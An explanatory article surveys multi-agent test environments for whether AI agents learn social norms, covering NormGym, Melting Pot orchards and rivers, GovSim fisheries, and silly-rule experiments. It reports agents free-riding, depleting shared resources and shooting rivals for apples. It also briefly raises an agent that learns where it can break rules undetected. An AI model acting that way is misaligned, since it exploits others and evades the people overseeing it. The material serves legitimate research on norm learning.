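# Multi-agent environments for testing whether artificial agents learn social norms

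## What does it mean for an artificial agent to learn a social norm?

A social norm is a rule that the members of a group maintain by accepting some behaviour and reacting against the rest. For about a decade, artificial intelligence researchers have built small simulated communities with such rules, then added a new agent (any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it) to see whether it can learn what the others will tolerate. The early communities were games for agents that learn by trial and error, while the recent ones mostly test language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

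*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test environment with the example of a robot on its first day in a care home. The home has unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. The robot's sensors will show it every clear route across the common room, but not which of them annoy people. It has to learn that by watching where the staff walk and noticing who gets scolded.

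Suppose that by evening the care-home robot walks the right way round the common room. It may have worked out the rule itself, or a nurse may have told it. It may also have known from its training text that people dislike anyone crossing in front of a television, or it may just have followed someone all day. A video of the room would look the same in each case, but we would expect quite different behaviour in the next care home depending on which explanation is true. To tell these explanations apart, we need a fairly exact definition of a norm.

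### What holds a norm in place

NormGym builds on an account of norms from law and economics. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked how a group with no police could still deter wrongdoing. In the terms that grew out of their work, a norm is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not permitted, backed by other people's reactions to violations. A sanction is any cost that someone imposes on an agent for a violation, such as a fine, criticism or exclusion. It counts as third-party punishment when the person imposing it was not the victim. A classification institution, or rule-maker, is a source that announces which behaviour is punishable, such as a chief, a court or a displayed rule.

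Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller occasionally gets a chance to skimp on an order. Suppose an order sells for 10 and costs 6 to fill, so an honest sale earns 4 and skimping saves the whole 6. If only the cheated buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses 4 and is still 2 ahead. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 8, which is more than cheating saved. (The figures are illustrative and ignore the discounting of future profits.) So the seller is deterred only if the buyer who was not cheated also stays away.

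That buyer faces two difficulties. The first is that each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so the two have no common trigger for a boycott. A public rule-maker supplies one, even if it has no power to punish anyone. The harder problem is that a boycotter gives up a useful purchase without undoing the wrong. Hadfield and Weingast answer that a buyer who fails to boycott reveals that the system no longer seems worth supporting. The seller and the other buyer then stop expecting boycotts, and neither buyer is protected by deterrence. Giving up one purchase keeps that protection going, provided that the rule-maker's labels agree often enough with the buyer's own sense of having been wronged.

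On this account, once members reliably punish the same things, each complies out of ordinary self-interest. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) concludes that anyone trying to understand a community's norms should watch what its members punish as well as what they do. The rules need not come from a visible body. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe groups whose classification exists only in conduct and belief. An outsider to such a group, including the care home, can learn the classification only by seeing which tempting actions people avoid and which are punished when someone takes them.

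Philosophers have long objected to explaining norms by sanctions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) collects the main objections: some norms carry no sanctions, and people often follow a norm even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. These objections target older cost-benefit models, but they also raise some doubt about any theory that begins with punishment.

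In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that people conform to a social norm because they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to conform (a normative expectation). Sanctions may reinforce the norm but are not necessary. The preference to conform lasts only as long as these expectations do. Bicchieri gives the example of a motorcycle club whose riders all wear a red bandanna and take offence at anyone who does not. If the club vanishes, the last member still owns the bandanna but no longer has a norm to follow. Moral norms differ in this respect, since "everyone else did it" is a fair excuse for not paying one's dues but not for murder.

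*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) offers a third account, which models a person as something like a language model, who acts by completing the pattern of what someone like them does in a situation like this, without calculating costs and benefits. People reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions work by informing people. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about what prime ministers may do, even though the prime minister never hears of it and so is not punished.

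These accounts would have a tester look for different things:

- Hadfield and Weingast's account directs attention to whether the agent can predict what the group will punish, whether it can find the source that the group relies on, and whether it joins in the punishing.
- A follower of Bicchieri would hold the penalty fixed, change what the agent has reason to believe about other people's conduct and opinions, and see whether its behaviour moves.
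- Leibo and colleagues' definitions amount to an experiment on memory. Replace the agent's memories of people doing one thing with memories of people doing another, and its choice should shift. Add a memory of a stranger earning a rebuke for some act, and that act should become less likely.

The last of these is easy to run on a language-model agent because its memory is a text file. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms by observing sanctions. Researchers can test this in a simulated community.

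Test builders have mostly chosen classification and sanction, which seems sensible to me because a program can count violations and penalties but has to infer expectations.

 

[Correction: the sentence above should read "Test builders have mostly gone with classification and sanction, for a practical reason: a program can count violations and penalties, but it can only infer expectations."]

Leibo and colleagues criticise theories built on payoffs because they depend on numbers that the modeller picks, and small changes in those numbers can reverse the result. The modeller also picks the size of the penalty in a simulated community, and a small change there can reverse the result too.

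### Four abilities that look alike

A language model has already learned many ordinary conventions before it is tested. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the appropriateness theory, describes a puzzle from 2016 about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside. The puzzle looked hard when designers expected to write the difference into a reward by hand, but a language model has already learned that a phone probably has an owner. Multiple-choice tests about familiar social situations measure this kind of knowledge, and a high score is no evidence that the model could learn a custom it has never encountered.

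Obeying a stated rule differs from discovering a norm because the agent doesn't need to understand the community, though it still has to plan its route around the rule. When Li and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the norm outright, it finished its whole task without a violation in 90.7% of test episodes, compared with 44.0% when it had to discover the norm for itself. The model and the rooms were the same in both cases, so most of the difficulty lies in discovering the norm.

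To infer an unstated rule, an agent must link a sanction to the act that caused it and then guess which feature of the act mattered. If a customer in a café is reprimanded while walking past the counter, the reason might be where they walked, which direction they were going, when they did it or which group they belong to. Each explanation would rule out different behaviour in future. An agent that copies its neighbours can behave correctly without working out which explanation is right.

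Learning a norm can also include learning to help enforce it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that artificial agents will have to do this, as people do, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that flouts the law. If agents that never punish replace human trading partners who do, people lose part of their incentive to comply. In NormGym, the newcomer can only move in four directions or wait, and cannot punish anyone.

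The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a distinction that cuts across these abilities, between normative competence and normative compliance. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust future behaviour. Normative compliance is following the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. Both have formulas, which belong with the discussion of measurement. A competent agent might learn where it can break a rule undetected, and an agent that tries to comply might still break a rule because it has misread it.

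People can also understand a norm and still break it when nobody can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to divide $10 with another. The proposer could pick an even split, pick $8 to $2 in their own favour, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know that they had. When the other player could not tell whether the coin or the proposer had picked the $8 to $2 split, choosing that split outright became the most frequent choice.

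NormGym sanctions every violation, so an agent that merely dislikes penalties and an agent that respects the rule have reason to act the same way. NormGym scores therefore provide evidence about competence but little about compliance in the essay's sense.

### Games, rewards and language models

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher total reward become more likely. The standard formal model for several such agents in one world is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$; a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which gives the probability of the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and every agent's action; and a separate reward $R_i$ for each agent. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state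 depends only on the current state and actions.

A norm enters as an extra layer. A classification $C(s,a)$ labels each action in each state 1 or 0, permitted or not, and a sanctioning scheme specifies how the agents respond to a violation. The transition function stays as it was, so a forbidden move still works. In NormGym the newcomer's reward at each step is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega,$$

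where $\omega$ is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. An agent that cuts across a forbidden tile gets to the door sooner and pays $\lambda$ for it. The layout of the room gives no hint that the tile is special.

A language-model agent runs in a loop: a program describes the current scene in a prompt, the model writes out some reasoning and names an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt. The model's parameters do not change during the test, so anything the agent learns must be in the prompt. For Li and colleagues' agents, the prompt contains the last ten steps, a record of the violations the agent has observed, and its written belief about the norm, which it revises as it goes.

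"Learning" covers two different processes. Li and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent from scratch for a million steps on each norm, while the language models had 200 steps. Newcomers to a care home are more like the language models, and they too bring a lifetime of prior experience.

### Why experimenters choose silly rules

A language model's prior experience makes it hard to test whether the model can learn a new norm. If a simulated café has a rule against taking other people's food, the model can comply from the first step without observing anyone. The experimenter would record perfect behaviour but would not find out whether the model can learn a community's norms by observing it.

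The remedy is to use silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield points out that a newcomer can reason its way to a rule about sharing food, since most groups that last would need one. A rule that people must leave by one particular door can't be worked out this way, so the agent has to learn it from evidence. NormGym has 50 silly rules, including ones that close off a zone or a door, impose a rhythm of moving and waiting, require a queue to bend into an L or a staircase, or fix the order in which people may claim seats.

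Silly rules resemble some real human norms. Leibo and colleagues count arbitrariness among the basic features of human norms, and give handshakes and black clothes at funerals as examples. Silly rules also don't entirely remove the influence of prior knowledge. A model that has read about queues will think of queues when it sees people in a line, so only the shape is new to it. Human newcomers often rely on asking what a rule is for, which doesn't help when the rule is arbitrary. Success with silly rules is good evidence that an agent learned from the community, but failure is harder to interpret because the same agent might do better with a rule that had a purpose.

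### The parts of a test environment

Every environment of this kind must give the agent a goal, because otherwise it could avoid every violation by standing still. The goal may involve a shared resource, such as a crop, or a task of the agent's own. In NormGym, the newcomer has two goals in sequence, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving.

It also needs members, which are the newcomer (the agent under test) and the background agents, whose behaviour the experimenter scripts or trains in advance. NormGym's communities have six to ten agents in all, and at least one background agent breaks the norm during the learning period, because otherwise the newcomer would never see another agent sanctioned.

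Sanctions can be public or private, immediate or delayed, certain or occasional. Li and colleagues chose the combination that is easiest to learn from, in which a red X immediately appears on the offender and everyone can see it. They acknowledge that real feedback is noisier.

The rules may come only from the members' habits, as in NormGym, or from an object in the world that the agents can consult. Hadfield's group builds such objects and calls them altars. An altar has authority only because the agents all expect one another to consult it when deciding whom to punish.

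NormGym's main measure is joint success, the share of test episodes in which the agent finishes its task without any violations. Li and colleagues arranged every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A route planner that has no information about the norm completes 100% of its tasks in these episodes, but its joint success is zero.

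## How does a shared resource create a need for norms?

In most test communities before NormGym, the agents depended on a shared resource, such as an orchard or a lake, so misbehaviour did damage and the agents could benefit from a rule against it. In NormGym, crossing a forbidden tile does no harm, and the newcomer's only reason to avoid it is the penalty.

The idea comes from economics. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Olson formalised the logic of free-riding in 1965, Hardin made the example of the ruined common pasture famous in 1968, and Ostrom showed in 1990 that real communities often avoid ruin by having members monitor one another and by imposing graduated sanctions.

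A shared resource can create a free-riding problem, a coordination problem or both. In a free-riding problem, every agent wants the resource but would rather leave the planting, cleaning or restraint that maintains it to the others. In a coordination problem, any of several choices would work as long as everyone makes the same one, as with driving on the left or the right. Drivers benefit from using the same side as everyone else, but free-riders gain by breaking a rule even when they know it, so a rule against free-riding usually needs sanctions.

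### An orchard and a river

The standard versions of these problems come from Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 small game worlds built at DeepMind. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact rules. In Commons Harvest, agents walk around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. With three or more, the chance is 0.025 per step, an average wait of 40 steps. The average wait is 200 steps with two apples left and 1,000 with one. With none, the apple never grows back.

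An agent alone in this orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent with neighbours has a reason to eat it earlier, since one of them may take it first.

Clean Up has seven agents, an orchard and a river. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. Pollution builds up at a constant rate. Any agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard to get close enough, and cleaning gives no reward.

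*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) classes Commons Harvest as a problem of over-exploitation and Clean Up as one of under-provision. Agents can free-ride in both, on others' restraint in the orchard in Commons Harvest and on others' labour at the river in Clean Up. Clean Up is harder for agents that learn from reward. Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard kinds of agent, some on the group's average reward instead of their own, and then tested them with unfamiliar partners. In Clean Up, only the agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than an agent acting at random.

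### How an orchard recovered without a norm

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used an earlier version of the orchard. Its agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam didn't directly change either agent's reward, but both lost time they could have spent collecting apples.

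A single agent learned to harvest apples sustainably, but a group went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved at random and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard bare in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its original level.

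The agents learned to shoot rivals with a beam that removed them from the orchard. When apples were scarce, this let an agent eat what its rival would have eaten, and over time the agents did it when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents in the orchard at any moment, the apples had time to grow back, so someone who saw only the harvest figures might wrongly conclude that the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

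In another run, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who mostly ruined the land left to them. Walls with a single entrance made territories easier to hold and incomes less equal. A territory could become a norm if the other agents respected its boundary and punished anyone who crossed it, but here the territory depended on its owner's beam.

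Perolat and colleagues measured the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode they were still finding apples, and how rarely they shot one another. The orchard had no rule that agents could break, so there were no violations to count.

### One field and three colours

Allelopathic Harvest combines free-riding with a coordination problem. (Allelopathy is the suppression of one plant by another.) Sixteen agents share 348 berry plants, initially 116 each of red, green and blue. Eight agents prefer red and eight prefer green. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. It can change the colour of any unripe plant, but gets no reward for doing so.

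The ripening rule is the same in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, and in version 2.0. At each step an unripe berry ripens with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6}\, b,$$

where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour on the whole map. In an evenly mixed field $b$ is 116 and $p$ is 0.00058. In a field of one colour $b$ is 348 and $p$ is 0.00174, so every berry ripens three times as fast.

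The table gives the income of an agent that prefers green in a full episode of 2,000 steps. The figures are based on generous simplifications: the field has the stated colours from the start, agents eat each berry the moment it ripens, all sixteen agents eat the same number of berries, and none of them loses time to planting or fighting.

| Field | Berries eaten | Income of an agent that prefers green |
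|---|---|---|
| Even mix, agents eat whatever is nearest | 25 | 34 |
| Even mix, agents divide the berries by taste | 25 | 42 |
| All red | 76 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 151 |

An agent that prefers green berries would most like an all-green field, but it earns far more reward in an all-red field than in a mixed one, even if the mixed field's berries always go to the agents that like them best. An agent that prefers red would most like an all-red field, and it too does far better in a field of the other colour than in a mixed one.

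The result depends on the rewards the designer chose. If a preferred berry gave a reward of 5 instead of 2, the agent would earn about 93 in the mixed field with berries divided by taste, and would be right to resist the red field.

The free-riding problem is worst at the start. Under the same simplifications, the number of berries that ripen across the field each step is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the sum of the squares of the three colour counts. In a field with equal numbers of each colour, turning one blue plant red raises that sum from 40,368 to 40,370. This adds 0.02 of a berry over the whole episode, divided among sixteen agents. The planter's share is about a tenth of what it could have earned by spending one step eating. The last plant to change colour adds 347 times as much as the first. Planting therefore becomes worthwhile only after many others have done it, and an agent learning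 by trial and error gets almost no encouragement to begin.

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original game, which had 24 agents and five colours. The agents learned by habit, without planning ahead, but still settled on a common colour. Some worked against their own preferences to reach that agreement.

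Köster and colleagues call the outcome a convention, which needs only Bicchieri's empirical expectations. A red field would reflect a norm only if members also treated planting other colours as forbidden and reacted against it. Agents can react by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for a while and reduces its reward by 10, as much as it gets from eating ten berries of a colour it dislikes. *Altared Environments* describes a version with an altar in the middle of the field that displays the colour to plant.

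### Language models share a lake

Agents that learn by reward need thousands of episodes to discover that an orchard can run out, but a language model can be told this in a paragraph. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake of 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish do not recover and the run ends. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

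The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. If everyone takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the third catch empties the lake. Each agent is still tempted to take more than 10. If one agent takes an extra ton from a full lake, the group must catch two tons less than usual the following month to restore the stock. A sole owner would lose two tons to gain one, but when five agents split the cut equally, the one that took the extra ton loses only 0.4.

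Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed badly. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, and many smaller models ruined it in the first month. When the agents could not talk, overuse rose by a little over a fifth. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that everyone could catch without shrinking the stock, made the resource last four months longer on average, so many of the failures evidently came from not working through the arithmetic.

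Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern before adding a fifth, which knew nothing of what had happened before and was told to maximise its own profit. The resource survived in 33.3% of runs, down from 53.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch, heard the others' objections and cut back. This is close to learning a norm, but the newcomer didn't have to infer the rule because the others explained it. Sanctions rarely came up in the conversations, where only about 1% of remarks fell into a category that covered both punishment and excuses.

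### What newer models changed

A year later, the basic fishery was no longer hard for the better models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all 12 months in every run. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but with Piatti's added sentence it lasted the full year with the largest possible catch.

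In their most telling experiment, Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but had the agents share a house, where they had to remove trash before it made the place unlivable. Nearly all the models succeeded, including several whose fishery had collapsed within two months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models put more weight on avoiding a loss than on securing a gain. The agents also began discussing a rota, which never happened in the fishery, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned the custom of taking turns at chores from their training text. If so, the agents did not have to learn a norm in the house because they already had one.

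Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has more power than the others and can destroy the pool by taking too much, however well the agents reason. Across six models, survival time fell sharply as the leader's rate of extraction rose (a correlation of −0.93), but it was only weakly related to scores on tests of the underlying reasoning. Six models is a small sample, but the contrast with GovSim makes sense. In GovSim, all five agents have equal power, so the group mainly has to work out a safe catch and agree on it. That helps little when a more powerful agent can ignore the agreement.

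In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had the agents elect a leader who proposed a policy for the month. They also made regrowth random, anywhere from nothing to a tripling, so no agent could calculate a safe catch exactly. Elected leadership raised the welfare score by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. Each agent still chose its own catch in private, so the policy was a public statement of what to do, with no automatic penalty for ignoring it.

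Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed. To eat, each agent must catch 7 units of fish a round or draw on savings, and it drops out for good when its savings are gone. With plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could sustainably yield only 28 units a round for agents that together needed 35, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Because Rehm added the need for food, these percentages can't be compared with GovSim's.

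The strongest models in this line of work still deplete a shared orchard. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. These rules govern how the world works, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste, and aren't imposed by one agent on another. The agents kept notes over five attempts at the same world but could not talk to each other.

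Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, and discovering the hidden rules often improved performance. But fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river in the river game, and every team in the orchard game eventually ate the last apple. In teams of different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean for everybody, to its own disadvantage. No single agent could keep the orchard from running out, because the others could eat any apples it left. These results are compatible with DeepSeek-V3's success in the fishery, where the agents talked every month and had only one number to manage.

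### What a rise in welfare can show

One way to design a test of norm learning is to make the norm the solution to the dilemma. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines the orchard, the river and marked territories into one world, with norms such as not emptying the orchard, cleaning the river when it gets too dirty and paying whoever cleans it. Making the norm the solution helps the learner because an agent that walks past ripe apples is giving something up, and newcomers to this world treat such apparent lapses of self-interest as evidence of a norm.

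When agents share a resource, those that learn and follow the norms should become better off. If they don't, something is wrong with the norms or the learning. But welfare can also rise for many other reasons. Perolat's agents raised it by shooting other agents, DeepSeek-V3 could have raised it by arithmetic, and one agent that cleans generously can raise everyone's income. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents copy the strategies of higher-earning peers, so good behaviour can spread without any agent working out what the group forbids.

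The newcomer's own reward is an even worse guide to whether it has learned the norm. In one Melting Pot test of Clean Up, the existing members clean the river consistently and never object to agents that don't, so a newcomer scores best by eating apples and letting the others clean.

Allelopathic Harvest allows a better test because its useful norm is partly arbitrary. Red, green and blue fields are equally productive. An experimenter could have one community enforce planting red and another enforce planting blue, a colour no agent prefers, and see whether the same newcomer plants red in the first and blue in the second. The newcomer could not work out which colour to plant from general knowledge about farming or from the payoffs alone, though it might still be copying its neighbours.

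When a norm has no bearing on the dilemma, as with a silly rule, welfare is nearly useless as a measure of learning, so the experimenter has to count violations instead. A newcomer that takes a longer route to respect a pointless boundary has learned the rule, but it eats fewer apples than one that ignores the boundary, unless the penalties make up the difference. Silly rules can still help a group indirectly, as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) argues.

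Researchers can also describe a dilemma in a language model's prompt without simulating it. Rehm did this in a side experiment where agents voted on a law that would permanently remove one agent. The law and the state of the lake stayed fixed, and only a short note shown to the voters changed. When the law would remove the voter itself, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note. No fishing followed these votes, so there was no welfare to measure. Likewise, if a norm is tested with such a story, the agent's answers may depend heavily on the story's wording, and even perfect compliance would not show whether the norm could keep a real lake alive.

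## Who punishes violations, and what do agents learn from punishment?

The agents in Perolat's orchard shot one another with a beam to get at the apples, with no rule involved. The same beam works as a sanction when agents aim it at rule-breakers. In NormGym, the program itself penalises every violation immediately and without error. In most of the reinforcement-learning communities, agents have to punish one another, and they learn to do so from scratch while also learning what to avoid.

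### What the designer decides

The tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) lists the sanctions that human groups use, from mockery to prison. Artificial communities have a narrower range. In a grid world, a sanction is nearly always a loss of points or time, and in a community of language models that can only talk, it may be exclusion from the discussion.

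The penalty has to exceed what the offender gains. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate the threshold for a public goods game in which five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of that point and loses 0.4. If the other four players each impose a fine of $\delta$ on anyone who keeps the point, contributing is the better choice when $4\delta > 0.4$, or $\delta > 0.1$. In their simulations, the agents cooperated fully once the fine reached 0.3, even when imposing it reduced the punisher's own payoff by as much as 1.4.

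Those agents punish according to a formula, though, so they can't choose to avoid the expense. When punishing is a choice, each group member would rather someone else paid for it, since everyone benefits from the deterrence. In these games, punishers commonly spend 1 token to take 3 from the target, as in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

Language models don't seem to readily take up punishment that is costly to the punisher. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a costly punishment stage to a public goods game, which raises cooperation among people, did not raise it among language-model agents of any size tested. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their own community in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose, never for members to impose at a cost to themselves.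 An evolutionary search over rules did find penalties that members impose at their own cost.

A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily teach agents more. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents in NormGym, giving them 10 points for each goal and deducting 20 for a violation and 5 for a collision. Without the penalties, agents using one of the two network designs tested completed every task on a familiar layout, but avoided violations in only 6.7% of episodes. With the penalties, the share of episodes in which they completed the task without a violation rose only to 8.0%, while overall task completion fell to 10.7%. The agents often waited, and seem to have learned that moving was dangerous.

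The designer also decides who can see a sanction and whether it identifies the offence. Only the target learns from a private sanction, while every agent that sees a public marker like NormGym's can learn from it. A beam takes away points without showing which recent act was the cause. *Punish and Voice*, which combined a laboratory experiment on people with a simulation of the same game, found that punishment promoted cooperation more effectively when a message about the norm accompanied it. Agents in the grid worlds get no such message and have to work out the offence from timing and repetition.

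### The poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a community of agents that must learn both to enforce a rule and to obey it. In each episode, eight agents drawn from a population of twelve spend 1,000 steps on a small grid eating berries of 24 colours. The agents' difficulty is a lack of information, since berries are plentiful and there is no shared resource to ruin.

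Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, the agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard for the agent to connect the lower rewards with the pink one, which researchers call a credit-assignment problem.

Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. If it hits, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. Where a rule exists, an agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked. The other agents then see it in a different colour, but it can't see its own mark. Hitting a marked agent earns the shooter an extra 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark.

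Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the no-rule condition, no agent is marked and shooting never earns a reward. In the important-rule condition, pink berries are taboo. In the silly-rule condition, berries of one harmless colour are also taboo.

Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the pink berries. With either set of rules they did, and their groups ended up earning more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. The penalty is smaller than the harm from the poison, which reduces an agent's earnings by 36 points over its next twelve berries. But the penalty comes all at once and, after the other agents have become good at punishing, soon after the agent eats the berry.

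The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents. Then they got better at catching marked ones, so the number of correct punishments rose. They started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments declined along with the offences.

The payoffs help to explain this order. If a fraction $p$ of an agent's hits land on marked agents, its average gain per hit is

$$15p - 20(1-p),$$

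which is positive only when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that shoots at whoever is nearby will usually lose points, so it has to learn to pick its targets before punishing is worth the trouble. And while the shooting is still wild, an agent that eats a pink berry is in little more danger than one that doesn't. It can't learn to comply until its neighbours have learned to punish.

### Why a pointless rule speeds up learning

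Surprisingly, groups did better for a while with the silly rule than without it. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total income in each. The silly-rule groups earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the first two differences remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. Early on, these groups ate more taboo berries than the other groups, as expected with twice as many forbidden colours. Later they ate fewer, even counting both colours together.

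Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. Agents chase an offender and aim the beam in the same way whatever the offence, so practice on one rule carries over to another. To comply, however, they have to learn to recognise each forbidden berry. If agents eat at random, one berry in 24 gets them marked under the important rule alone, and one in 12 when the silly rule is added. With more agents marked, more of the early, clumsy shots earn a reward. The group becomes good at punishing sooner, so eating a pink berry is reliably punished sooner, and the agents learn to leave pink berries alone.

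Under this explanation, a second useful taboo should provide as much practice as a silly one, because the agents see the same mark and receive the same reward for both colours. A silly rule makes a cleaner experiment, since avoiding a harmless berry can't by itself increase any agent's reward.

The evidence that practice is what matters is correlational. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules. With only the important rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39, which is not statistically significant with 15 populations. Köster and colleagues point out that such correlations could be misleading, because everything the agents in a population do affects everything else.

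To test what individual agents had learned, the experimenters took agents out of their communities at various stages of training and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from the silly-rule groups had learned sooner to avoid the pink berry and to shoot the marked agent. The extra rule therefore changed what individual agents learned, and because the experimenters imposed it, we can be fairly confident that it caused the improvement. It plausibly worked by giving agents practice at punishing, but this inference rests on the order of events and on correlations that are strong in only one of the two conditions.

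The earlier preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, reports that some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately and then relapsed into shooting unmarked agents. This didn't happen in populations that also had the silly rule. The silly rule's benefit varied with the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay of the poison. It tended to be larger in bigger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though it didn't rise steadily. Across group sizes, it peaked at eight agents, the standard setting. The researchers had measured the benefit in the part of training where the standard setting had already shown it, so a peak at eight is partly to be expected.

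The silly rule raised the agents' income only in the middle of training. Once agents can enforce their important rule, the silly one mostly wastes their effort and brings them penalties.

### Silly rules as evidence about a group

Silly rules serve a different purpose in an earlier model, from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). Its agents know every rule and need no practice at punishing, but they don't know how many other members of their group will punish.

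Each encounter in the model involves a potential victim and a bystander, both members of the group, and an outsider who may break a rule. Some members always punish when they are bystanders, and others never do. Punishers give up a little payoff in every encounter to signal that they are punishers, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is one. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. A member can leave the group for good at any time, and should do so if it believes that fewer than half of the others are punishers.

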